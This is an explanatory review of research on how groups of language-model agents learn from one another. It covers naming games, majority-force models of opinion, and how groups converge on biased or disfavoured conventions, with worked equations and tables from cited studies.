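# Social learning and majority influence among machine learning models: how groups spread correct and incorrect conventions

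## What does it mean for models to learn from one another?

Social learning among machine learning models happens when one model's answers or behaviour change because of other models' outputs or actions. It occurs when a model reads another model's answer, takes over work that another model began, or is trained on text that another model wrote. Psychologists and economists have long studied the same process in people, who copy one another because others often know something useful. But copying spreads mistakes as well as knowledge, and a group of models can come to share a right, wrong or arbitrary answer that nobody chose for the group.

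In a small example, five copies of a language model must each multiply 17 by 24 without showing any working. Three answer 408, which is correct, and two answer 398. A program then pastes all five answers into a new prompt, and each copy answers again. This time all five answer 408.

Each running copy is an *agent*, and the other four are its *peers*. If the two agents in the minority changed their answers because of what their peers had said, that was social learning. It was also *conformity*, which means moving to the answer most peers give, whether or not it is right. Conformity helped here, but on another run three agents might happen to start with 398, and the same tendency could then lead the whole group to the wrong answer. Many experiments on conformity in language models follow a similar design, according to the review of earlier work in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*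 (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026). The experimenters record a model's answer, show the model what a majority said, and count how often the answer changes.

Suppose each of the five agents instead writes one part of a program and must name the column that identifies customers either `customer_id` or `client_id`. Neither name is more correct, but the program breaks if the agents mix them. Once all five use `client_id`, each has a reason to keep using it as long as the others do. A *convention* is a shared answer or practice that each member of a group keeps because the others keep it.

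### How a model produces an answer

A language model takes some text, called its context, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of "so long and thanks for", after which a model might assign 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a token with probability 0.9 followed by one with probability 0.8 makes a two-token answer with probability 0.72.

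Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model in the multiplication case assigns probabilities of 0.7 to 408, 0.2 to 398 and 0.1 to 418. Five identical copies can then disagree, because each draws its answer separately. How much they disagree depends on a setting called temperature. For single-token answers, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the probabilities become roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. As T approaches zero, every copy gives 408 every time, and the copies have nothing to learn from one another unless their prompts differ.

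Peers' answers enter this calculation as extra context. After reading that three peers said 398, the model might put 0.45 on 408 and 0.5 on 398. That shift in the probabilities is the social learning. One changed answer is weak evidence of it, because a model that first answered 408 would give a different answer 30 percent of the time if asked again without peers' answers. An experimenter has to ask many times, with and without the peers' answers, and compare the rates.

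### Prompt, memory and weights

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, write a model's output X as a draw from $P(X \mid \theta, C)$, where C is the context and θ stands for the weights, the numbers inside the network that training sets. A peer can therefore affect the output only by changing C or θ.

In the multiplication case, the peers' answers went only into the prompt, which is part of C. Their effect may be strong, but it is lost when the conversation ends because this kind of learning, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, leaves every weight unchanged. A fresh copy of the model would again assign 0.7 to 408.

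Many agents also keep a memory of past encounters. A program saves text from one session, searches it during a later one, and pastes whatever it finds into the new context. If one of the five agents saved the note "the group agreed on 398", the mistake can return in a later session. If the search misses the note, the agent answers as though the group had never met. Xu and colleagues compare this memory to a diary, which helps only if someone consults it and the new situation is similar enough to the old one to bring the entry to mind. They also warn that when software saves untrusted text automatically, one misleading input can keep affecting later sessions.

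Training on other models' output changes θ itself. Suppose a developer collects the group's final answers, including 398, and trains the next version of the model to reproduce them. The new version might assign 398 a probability of 0.5 even with no peers in its context. Every copy of it would do the same, including copies that never interacted with the original five. Models also influence one another's training by judging responses. One standard stage of training uses pairs of responses, one marked as better than the other, and Jurafsky and Martin note that the judge may be a person or another language model.

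Memory and training both outlast the conversation, but memory is easier to undo. Anyone with access can read a saved note and delete it. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, a direct edit to the weights leaves no record of which fact it overwrote or how to restore it.

Some newer systems blur the line between use and training. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) describes an agent whose weights change while it works. Its ordinary actions are draws from

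$$\pi_{\theta_0+\Delta_t}(\cdot \mid q, h_t, m_t),$$

where q is the task, $h_t$ the working context at step t, $m_t$ the written memory, $\theta_0$ the original weights and $\Delta_t$ a small adjustment that the agent acquires along the way. Setting $\Delta_t$ to zero gives back the usual agent, with fixed weights and a file of notes. In a system like this, a peer's answer could in principle reach the weights within a single task.

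### What makes a shared answer a convention

The standard account of convention comes from the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), which builds on the idea of a coordination problem. In a coordination problem, several people each do best by fitting their choice to everyone else's, and more than one combination of choices would work. In Lewis's example, drivers care little whether they keep left or right as long as the others do the same, but a mixture puts everyone in danger.

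*Convention for One Thought* (2026) sets out the simplest version of Lewis's game. Two players choose between two options, and each scores 1 if the choices match and 0 if they do not. Drivers play the same game when they meet on a road and each must keep left or right. If a share q of the other drivers keep right and a driver meets one of them at random, keeping right scores q on average and keeping left scores 1 − q, so keeping right is better whenever q is above one half. With 90 percent of drivers on the right, the averages are 0.9 and 0.1. No driver who keeps right gains by switching alone, so the practice sustains itself without agreement or enforcement.

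Lewis's full definition is stricter than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), a regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention when everyone conforms to it and expects the others to, all have roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes, and each prefers that everyone conform, provided at least all but one do. There must also be an alternative that everyone would have preferred to follow if the others had followed it, which makes the convention arbitrary. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

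These conditions are a lot to ask of a language model, and some philosophers think they are too much to ask of people. Tyler Burge argued that the members of an isolated society could follow a linguistic convention while believing that theirs was the only possible language, and Ken Binmore and Richard Moore have attacked the common-knowledge condition. If a convention requires neither awareness of alternatives nor common knowledge, it still requires each member's behaviour to depend on everyone else's. An experimenter can test for that in a group of models by changing what the peers do and seeing whether the agent changes too. A thousand copies of a model that all name Paris as the capital of France would presumably fail this test, so their agreement is not a convention. They agree because they have the same weights, and each would probably go on answering Paris if the rest switched to Lyon.

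### What an incorrect convention is

Whether a convention can be incorrect depends on the question that the group is answering.

Some questions have no right answer, such as what to name the column, or which name to choose in a naming game, where agents try to match one another's choice. The experiments in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) ran this game with groups of 24. Ye and Zino (2024) give a human example in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*. Writers of Spanish spelled the adverb meaning "only" as "solo" in the early nineteenth century, used "sólo" for most of the twentieth, and switched back in the 2010s. Neither spelling was a mistake, but a group can still fail to coordinate, or coordinate on something worse than it might have had. In Lewis's example of the second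 failure, two people want to meet, and three meeting places are worth 1.5, 1.2 and 1 to each of them. If they are in the habit of meeting at the worst place, they will keep doing so, because going alone to the best one is worth only 0.5. If "incorrect" means anything here, it means that a group is stuck with a convention worse than one it could have had.

Other questions depend on what the group's members prefer, such as whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre. In *Opinion dynamics*, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) distinguish an opinion, which is a subjective view, from a factual statement, whose truth does not depend on any individual. No outside standard can show that a policy view is right or wrong in the way that arithmetic shows 398 is wrong. But the group's public position can fail to match what its members privately think. In a set of simulated discussions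 in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 80 percent of the agents privately opposed the view under discussion. When the experimenters asked the agents in private how much opposition there was, they underestimated it by 14 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. A convention based on such a misjudgement is incorrect as a report of what the group thinks.

An arithmetic problem has a right answer, so a convention about it can be correct or incorrect in the ordinary sense. Suppose the answer is 408, but five agents settle on 398 and each keeps it because the other four do. The group has a convention in the loose sense, and it is false. It doesn't fit Lewis's account of convention well, because agents that score points for accuracy gain nothing by matching, and any one of them would do better to answer 408 alone. Something other than a need to coordinate must be keeping the group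 on the wrong answer.

### Following to be right and following to match

Easley and Kleinberg (2010), in *Network Effects*, distinguish two reasons for imitating other people. Their behaviour may carry information about what they know, so copying them can be sensible even against one's own evidence. Matching them may also bring a direct benefit, as with the fax machine, which was more useful to a buyer the more people already had one. An agent that copies its peers' answer to a sum does so for information, and benefits only if they are more likely to be right than it is. If it copies their name for a database column, it gains by matching, however little they know about databases.

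Matching others can also bring approval. In 1955 the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, defined informational influence as accepting what another person says as evidence about reality, and normative influence as conforming to another's positive expectations. They separated the two with a variant of Solomon Asch's experiment, in which people judge the lengths of lines after hearing others give wrong answers. Students sat behind partitions and saw lights that supposedly showed the others' choices. Some were also told that they belonged to a team and that the most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. The lights showed both sets of students the same choices, which were wrong on 24 of the judgments. Team members went along with the error 12.47 times on average, and the others 5.92 times. The prize for accuracy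 roughly doubled the mistakes, apparently because it gave the students a group to be loyal to. Seven of the fifteen team members mentioned a sense of obligation to the others without being prompted, and none of the students outside a team did.

Bito and colleagues looked for the same split in six language models by asking them whether to display a banana or an apple in a room, a question with no right answer. The prompt told the model that it was at a meeting with 19 other people, gave it a private preference for one fruit, reported that several participants favoured the other, and asked for its vote. The experimenters then changed the prompt one sentence at a time. When the ballot was public instead of secret, four of the six models voted with their peers more often, although the peers' opinions carried no more information than before. Five models conformed more when the prompt said that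 the vote would count in a performance review. Five also conformed more when it said that the peers had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting, which is a reason to think they know better. The models differed widely. GPT-5.1, for example, barely reacted to the public ballot but reacted strongly to the performance review.

The experiment shows that sentences about being watched change the probabilities, as do sentences about what the peers know, but neither effect requires a model to want approval. Such sentences might instead act as disguised instructions to agree. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* tested that possibility by deleting two parts of its prompts, a statement that others seemed supportive and a goal of fitting in. Without them, the conformity rate fell from 64.2 to 53.3 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 81.6 to 69.1 percent for Qwen3 235B, so most of the conformity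 came from the conversation itself. That conformity could come from treating the peers' views as evidence or from matching their position, since a conversation full of supporters provides both.

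## How do models settle on a convention when no answer is correct?

An agent that follows its peers on a factual question may be treating their answers as evidence about the facts. To study how agreement forms without that motive, researchers use the *naming game*, in which no name is more accurate than any other. A program picks two agents at random from a group, and each chooses a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they differ. Each agent then learns its partner's choice and adds the result to a short memory, and the program draws another pair. Agents never see what the rest of the group is doing, and they earn nothing extra if everyone agrees. A partner's choice is useful only for predicting what the next partner will choose.

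### The minimal model

*Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) traces the game to Luc Steels, whose agents in 1995 aligned their private vocabularies through repeated conversations. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2006), by Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, reduced the game to a single object and a rule that needs almost no intelligence. In each round one agent speaks and another hears. The speaker picks a word at random from the words it knows, or invents one if it knows none. If the hearer already knows the word, the round is a success and both agents forget every other word. If not, the hearer adds the word to its list.

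The table shows seven rounds among four agents, A to D, which all start with no words. The last four columns list each agent's words after the round.

| Round | Speaker and hearer | Word | Result | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | wib (new) | failure | wib | wib | none | none |
| 2 | C to D | tok (new) | failure | wib | wib | tok | tok |
| 3 | B to C | wib | failure | wib | wib | tok, wib | tok |
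| 4 | C to A | wib | success | wib | wib | wib | tok |
| 5 | D to B | tok | failure | wib | wib, tok | wib | tok |
| 6 | A to D | wib | failure | wib | wib, tok | wib | tok, wib |
| 7 | B to D | wib | success | wib | wib | wib | wib |

The group reached its convention partly by luck. In round 7, B had two words stored and could just as easily have used "tok". B and D would then have kept only "tok", splitting the group two against two.

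Such a group always agrees in the end. From any starting point, one agent might speak twice to each of the others and use the same word every time. A hearer that does not know the word learns it the first time, and by the second time both agents have dropped all other words. For N agents this takes 2(N − 1) rounds, or six rounds for four agents. If such a run always has at least some positive probability p, the chance that the group still disagrees after k runs of 2(N − 1) rounds is at most $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks towards zero. This does not establish how long agreement takes in practice. In simulations, Baronchelli and colleagues found that the number of rounds grows roughly as $N^{3/2}$, so a group four times as large needs about eight times as many rounds, or twice as many per agent. Many words stay in use for a long time before one suddenly takes over, and the change is sharper in larger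 groups.

Other computer scientists had studied how conventions form among simple learning programs in much the same way. In the 1990s Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied agents that switched to whichever action had earned them the most so far. In 2007 Sandip Sen and Stéphane Airiau had agents learn which side of the road to drive on by trial and error with randomly chosen partners. The experimenters wrote the learning rule themselves in all this work, but language models don't come with a hand-written rule for these games, so experimenters have to find out what rule a model follows by having it play.

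### Language models play the game

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, did this with groups of 24 agents, all copies of the same model. The agents chose from ten letters of the alphabet and remembered their last five games. Each player gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt described a two-player game without mentioning a group. Agents had to give their letter before their reason, so that the wording of an explanation could not sway the choice. The program also shuffled the list of letters separately for each player in every game, which later proved important.

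The experimenters tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, all with 70 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four formed conventions. At first, matches were rare and several letters were about equally popular, then one quickly took over. For three of the models, this had happened by about round 15, with the length of a round scaled to the size of the group. Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from up to 26 letters.

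In the minimal model every name has the same chance of winning, but among the language models some letters won far more often than others, and the favourites varied from model to model. One cause is *individual bias*, the preference a model shows before it has seen any peer. When the list contained the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, because a single agent with an empty memory chose A overwhelmingly often. On the ten-letter list, which left out A, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents still had favourites, but a statistical test found none in the first choices of Llama 2 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Groups of those two models still settled on some letters more often than others. This is *collective bias*, the tendency of a group to settle on one option more often than its members' individual bias implies.

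### How neutral agents make a biased group

To find the source of collective bias, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M, and recorded how often a Llama 3.1 agent chose each one after every likely history. In the table below, "Q/M" means that the agent played Q and its partner M. The two halves of each row show the same history with Q and M swapped, so an agent that treated the letters alike would have the same number in both halves.

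| Game | Memory | Chance of M next | Mirror-image memory | Chance of Q next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | empty | 0.508 | empty | 0.492 |
| Second | Q/M | 0.951 | M/Q | 0.995 |
| Second | M/M | 0.990 | Q/Q | 0.997 |
| Third | Q/M, then M/Q | 0.549 | M/Q, then Q/M | 0.152 |
| Third | Q/M, then M/M | 1.000 | M/Q, then Q/Q | 0.996 |
| Third | Q/Q, then Q/M | 0.936 | M/M, then M/Q | 0.841 |
| Third | M/M, then M/M | 0.999 | Q/Q, then Q/Q | 0.989 |

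The agent nearly always keeps a letter that has just matched and nearly always changes one that has just failed. In the second game, its four possible memories are about equally likely, and its average chance of choosing M across them is 0.487, still close to even. In the third game, the average across eight memories is 0.563.

Nearly four fifths of the lean towards M comes from agents that have failed twice. These agents have tried each letter once and chosen a different letter from their partner both times, so their history gives them no reason to prefer either. Yet those that played M first and Q second go back to M 85 percent of the time, while those that played Q first and M second go back to Q only 45 percent of the time.

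The game magnifies this small, six-point lean toward M. If two agents at this stage meet and choose independently, they match on M with probability 0.563², or about 0.32, and on Q with probability 0.437², or about 0.19, so 62 percent of the matches are on M. Agents keep a letter that has matched, so their next partners see more M than Q, and M's lead grows.

The first choices were only approximately "neutral", because a test of 10,000 choices could not have ruled out a true lean of about one percentage point towards M. But the group was not simply magnifying a tiny initial preference, because in the second game the average leaned slightly the other way. The asymmetry lies in how the model reacts to a mixed history, which a test of first choices cannot detect. Ashery and colleagues also found biased agreement with two other wordings of the prompt and with random strings of characters in place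 of letters. A version of Llama 3.1 without the later training in following instructions showed a strong bias by the second game, so that training is not the cause.

### Why the size of the group matters

Q and M are harmless, but the same process could operate on words that people care about. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) used eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his" or "old" and "young", with Phi-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen's QwQ-32B. It is a follow-up by the same three researchers and a fourth. Flint is named as Ashery in the first study.

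In groups of 24 agents, interaction changed individual bias in three ways. Groups of Llama 3.1 or GPT-4o magnified a preference that single agents already had between "American" and "Mexican". Groups of neutral agents came to favour "African" over "White". Groups choosing between "straight" and "gay" tended to settle on the word that their members had initially disfavoured. The outcome also varied by model. Single agents of all four models had similar preferences between "her" and "his", yet groups of Qwen and Phi-4 converged on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama converged on "his".

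Larger groups were more predictable. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of runs ending on "African" rose from 0.626 in the smallest of four group sizes to 0.720, 0.981 and 1.00 as the groups grew. A small group can agree within a few rounds on whichever word gets an early lead by chance. In a large group, these chance leads mostly cancel out, and the model's systematic reactions decide the result. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to around 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, gave the same range when it announced the study's publication in the journal *PNAS* in September 2026. However, large groups of Llama agents often failed to agree at all when the pair was "old" and "young" or "less" and "more".

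Testing models one at a time can miss how they behave in groups. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", and this preference reversed only in groups of six or more. A developer who tested one agent, or even five together, would have predicted the wrong word for a group of 24.

Flint and colleagues explain the certainty of large groups with a *mean-field equation*, which ignores chance and follows the average behaviour of an infinitely large group:

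$$\text{rate of change of } x_k \;=\; \sum_{i,j} P_k(i,j)\,x_i\,x_j \;-\; x_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, where a state is a particular list of past choices by the agent and its partners. With two words and a memory of five games, there are 1,365 possible states, including the empty one. $x_i x_j$ is the chance that a random pair consists of one agent in state i and one in state j, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the chance that their game moves the first agent into state k. Summing $x_i x_j P_k(i,j)$ over all pairs of states gives the rate at which agents enter state k. The $-x_k$ term is the rate at which they leave it, since every game rewrites an agent's memory.

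The equation is easier to follow with a memory of only one game. Suppose 60 percent of all choices are M, and 25 percent of agents currently remember "I played M and my partner played M". Two agents both play M with probability 0.6², or 0.36. If each agent plays once per unit of time on average, agents enter that state at a rate of 0.36 and leave it at a rate of 0.25, so the share of agents in it rises at a rate of 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11.

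The group stops changing when as many agents enter each state as leave it. This happens when all memories contain only the same word, provided that an agent with such a memory never plays the other word. Each of these two endpoints is stable if a group pushed slightly away from it would return. For Llama with "White" and "African", only "African" is stable. For GPT-4o with the same words, both are stable, so a group that already agrees on "White" could stay there. But without random variation, a group that starts with empty memories always follows the same path, which in this case leads to "African".

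These results come from simulated agents rather than 10,000 live copies of a model. For each possible memory, the researchers extracted the probabilities that the model assigned to the two words and stored them in a table. Each simulated agent looked up its memory in the table and drew a word with those probabilities, so running each case a thousand times took little computation. To check this method, the researchers compared the table for Phi-4 with 1,000 written answers for each of 64 memories. Four of the 64 differed significantly at the 5 percent level, about as many as expected by chance. They also ran groups of live models for three combinations of model and word pair, and the results closely matched the simulations. The method seems sound for this game, where an agent's choice depends on a handful of past moves. It would be much harder to apply to agents that hold open-ended conversations,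 because no table could list everything they might have read.

### Is this social learning?

Agents could also agree because they share the same weights rather than because they learn from one another. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, published in August 2026, shows how easily an experimenter can confuse the two. Its experiment used the naming game to test twelve openly available models, with 24 agents and ten names, and counted a convention as formed once 95 percent of the last 50 games were matches. Six models met that standard after 50 games, the earliest point possible, while the minimal model took a median of 2,076 games.

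Records of individual games survived for five of the six. In all five, the agents matched on the first name in the list in each of the first twenty games. Agents playing their first game could not have learned the name from a peer, because they had not yet seen one. Every agent saw the same list in the same order, and the program also filled in the first name whenever a reply was unreadable.

A shared habit, such as favoring the first name on a list, can produce agreement without any learning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each agent picks the first of ten names 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the others at random. Two agents given the same list match about 81 percent of the time. If each agent's list is shuffled separately, they match only 10 percent of the time, because the habit usually leads them to different names.

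In the next test, each agent got its own shuffled list. The five fast models still reached a convention, but they now took 75 to 129 games. Gemma 2 went from 130 games to 250. Qwen2.5-7B did worst, agreeing in only two of three runs and taking 14 to 24 times as long as before. R1-Distill, the one model trained for step-by-step reasoning, took no longer than before, although it settled on E instead of A. So much of the instant agreement had come from position in the list, and without that cue the agents had to interact to reach agreement. The five fast models and Gemma 2 still converged on the same name, which suggests that they also started with a shared preference for the name itself.

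This finding does not invalidate the 2025 study, because Ashery and colleagues shuffled the lists from the start. Their agents rarely matched in the early games, as expected without a common cue. But shuffling doesn't remove a preference for a particular letter, and their full-alphabet groups, which always chose A, look much like the fast groups in the benchmark. The better evidence for social learning comes from cases where first choices were close to evenly split, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ten letters or Llama 3.1 with Q and M.

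Another objection is that the models had already learned the experiment's expected result. For *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) showed 14 models the game's rules and asked whether they recognised them. Most identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a choice that has just worked. Fewer predicted that the game would converge on one choice. Barrie and Törnberg concluded that the agents might be reproducing results from their training data. They also objected that the code of the 2025 study they were criticising cut an agent's list of names down to the last one that had matched, which would make repetition trivial.

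Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defended their original study in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They asked models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. An agent that believed this and followed the textbook advice would keep its first successful name, so different pairs would settle on different names and the group would never agree. They added that cutting down the list treats all names alike, so it cannot explain why particular names win. They also pointed out that a few agents who never change their choice can overturn an established convention, which should not happen if the others are following a memorised script.

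The reply is persuasive about group-wide agreement, but it doesn't establish where the models learned to repeat what works. They may well have learned it from text about games. The origin of this habit matters less to the question of social learning than it seems, because a habit learned from text can still make an agent respond to its peers. The table for Q and M shows this response in two cases that differ only in the partner's choice. An agent that played Q in its first game plays M next 95 percent of the time if its partner played M, and 0.3 percent of the time if its partner played Q.

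With two letters, however, copying the partner looks the same as abandoning a letter that failed, because there is only one other letter to move to. A game with ten letters can distinguish the two. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran one with groups of 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, each able to meet only three neighbours. They shuffled the lists of letters and found no detectable preference among the letters in 2,000 first choices. The agents still formed conventions. Within about 200 games, half of the groups were using three or fewer letters, although only a minority had agreed on a single letter.

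Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared the agents' choices with two simple rules. The first, known as fictitious play, scores each letter by how often partners have recently used it. If partners used letter i in a share b(i) of the remembered games, its score is

$$U(i) = 100\,b(i) - 50\,\bigl(1-b(i)\bigr),$$

which is the average payoff from playing i against a partner who behaves like the recent ones. The second rule, reinforcement learning, scores each letter by the average payoff the agent itself has received from playing it, and gives untried letters a score of zero. Imagine an agent that played P and then M, and whose partner played Y both times. Under fictitious play, Y scores 100 and every other letter −50, so the agent should switch to Y. Under reinforcement learning, P and M score −50 and the eight untried letters all score zero, so Y is no more attractive than the other seven.

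Both rules predicted the agents' choices far better than chance, and after the early games they identified the letter an agent chose about equally often. But fictitious play assigned higher probabilities to the agents' choices at every length of memory tested, and its advantage was greatest when agents remembered only two games. The pattern does not seem limited to Gemini. When the researchers gave 240 of the recorded histories to two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini 95.4 percent of the time and GPT-4o-mini did so 94.2 percent of the time. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), which studied naming games across seven families of models, likewise found that an agent tends to play the majority name in its memory, and that this tendency is stronger in larger models.

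## When can a group hold a view its members would not choose alone, and when can a minority change it?

An agent in a naming game learns one partner's choice at a time. In other experiments, each agent sees everyone's current choice before making its own, so researchers can measure how a model responds to a majority of any size. They can then work out what a group of copies of that model will do, including whether it can stay on a view that its members would not choose if the group were evenly split.

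### Measuring the pull of a majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless opinions, "k" or "z", split evenly. A program repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents and their opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The reply became that agent's new opinion. Nothing in the prompt rewarded agreement. The agents had no memory, and the list left out the agent's own current opinion. The program also swapped the two letters at random to cancel any preference for one of them.

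If $N_A$ of the N agents hold opinion A and $N_B$ hold opinion B, the group's opinion is

$$m = \frac{N_A - N_B}{N}.$$

It runs from −1, when everyone holds B, to +1, when everyone holds A. An even split gives 0, and a 60–40 majority for A gives 0.2. The researchers recorded P(m), the chance that an agent picks A when the group's opinion is m. In a later study with meaningful opinions, De Marzo and other colleagues fitted the results with the rule

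$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\tanh\bigl(\beta(m+h)\bigr)+1\bigr],$$

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1. The number β is the *majority force*, which measures how strongly an agent's choice follows the group's current majority. The number h is the agent's bias towards A. An agent with h = 0.2 responds to an even split exactly as an unbiased agent would respond to a 60–40 majority for A.

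For the meaningless letters, h is zero, and the rule fitted all of the ten models except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go slightly against small majorities. The table shows what the rule implies for an unbiased agent.

| Share of peers holding A | Chance of picking A, β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 55% | 60% | 69% | 77% |
| 90% | 69% | 83% | 96% | 99% |

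### When can a group agree at all?

Suppose 60 percent of an unbiased group holds A. If β = 2, the next agent picks A with probability 0.69, so A's share tends to rise, which makes later agents even more likely to pick it. If β = 0.5, the next agent picks A with probability 0.55, and the group drifts back to an even split. The threshold between these two outcomes is β = 1, because tanh(βm) is close to βm for a small lead m, so if all the agents updated at once, the lead would be multiplied by about β.

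A majority's lead, m, stops growing when m = tanh(βm). At that point, 75 percent of the group holds the majority view if β = 1.1, and 98 percent does if β = 2. The remaining 2 percent matter if the goal is complete agreement. In a group of 50, they amount to one dissenter on average, so the group will often have none by chance. In a group of 1,000, they amount to about 20, and the group will almost never agree completely.

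When all of an agent's peers hold the same view, the agent departs from it with probability $1/(1+e^{2\beta})$, or roughly $e^{-2\beta}$. The expected number of dissenters among N agents is then about $Ne^{-2\beta}$. Complete agreement requires this number to fall below one, so β must be greater than ½ ln N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia derive the same threshold from the size of the group's random fluctuations.

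In experiments with 50 agents, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached complete agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Llama 3 70B moved clearly towards agreement but did not reach it within the limit of ten updates per agent on average. For most models, β fell as the group grew, while the β needed for complete agreement rose. A model's critical group size is the size at which these two values are equal.

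*Science Advances* published the study in 2026 under a new title, *AI agents can coordinate via majority following beyond human scale*. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* gives the critical sizes from that version: around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement at 1,000, the largest size tested. The University of Konstanz's announcement on AlphaGalileo, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, compares these limits with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 social relationships one person can supposedly maintain. The comparison is loose because agents reading a list of letters have no relationships to maintain.

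Unanimity becomes unlikely beyond the critical size, but a large majority can persist in much larger groups, until β drops to 1. At 30 agents, for example, the threshold value of β is 1.7, and with that β about 96 percent of a group still holds the majority view at any moment.

### How a group gets stuck on a view it does not favour

Letters have no meaning, so it doesn't matter whether a group settles on "k" or "z". In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) used the same method with 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Most were political, such as "gun control" and "gun rights", and a few were harmless, such as "coffee" and "tea". They tested nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and several open models, in groups of 50.

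One pair was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups of Gemma 3 27B that started evenly split always moved towards the first. When 70 percent of the agents started on the second, some runs ended on the first and others on the second. When 90 percent did, almost every run stayed with the second. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", Gemma groups always returned to renewable energy, however few agents started there. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B likewise returned to gender self-identification from every starting point.

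The fitted values of β and h explain the difference. A group is in balance when its opinion reproduces itself:

$$m = \tanh\bigl(\beta(m+h)\bigr).$$

Solving for h gives the bias at which a group with opinion m would stay where it is:

$$h = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}(m) - m,$$

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Suppose the agents lean towards A, so that h is positive. If the group is to stay on B, there must be a balance at some negative m. When β is above 1, the right-hand side climbs from minus infinity as m rises from −1, reaches a peak, and falls back to zero at m = 0. A bias higher than the peak leaves the group nowhere to rest on the B side. At the peak the slope is zero:

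$$\frac{1}{\beta(1-m^2)} - 1 = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = -\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}}.$$

Putting this value of m back into the equation for h gives the height of the peak:

$$h_c = \sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}} \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}}.$$

A disfavoured view can persist if β is above 1 and the bias against that view is smaller than $h_c$.

With β = 2, the square root is 0.707, its artanh is 0.881, and $h_c$ is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. Agents with a bias of h = 0.2 towards A pick A 69 percent of the time when the group is evenly split. But if 94 percent of the group already holds B, then m is −0.87, and they pick A only 6 percent of the time. Since the other 94 percent of updates go to B, the group stays as it is. The group tends to move to this 94 percent state if more than about 71 percent of the agents start on B, and to return to A if fewer do.

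When the bias rises to 0.3, an agent facing an even split picks A 77 percent of the time, not much more than 69 percent, but the group can no longer stay on B. Even with 94 percent of the agents on B, about 9 percent of updates go to A, and the majority gradually shrinks until almost everyone holds A.

A stronger majority force can keep a group on one view even when its members have a stronger preference for the other. At β = 3, $h_c$ is about 0.43. An agent with h = 0.4 picks its preferred view 92 percent of the time when the group is evenly split, yet a group of such agents can remain with 96 percent holding the other view.

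More than 60 percent of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B fell inside the region where a disfavoured view can persist, compared with about 60 percent for Gemini and about 30 percent for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested the region's boundary on 20 random pairs per model, running ten groups per pair with 95 percent of the agents starting on the disfavoured view. Groups below the boundary mostly kept that view and groups above it mostly returned to the favoured one, so the equation predicts how groups behave as well as summarising single answers.

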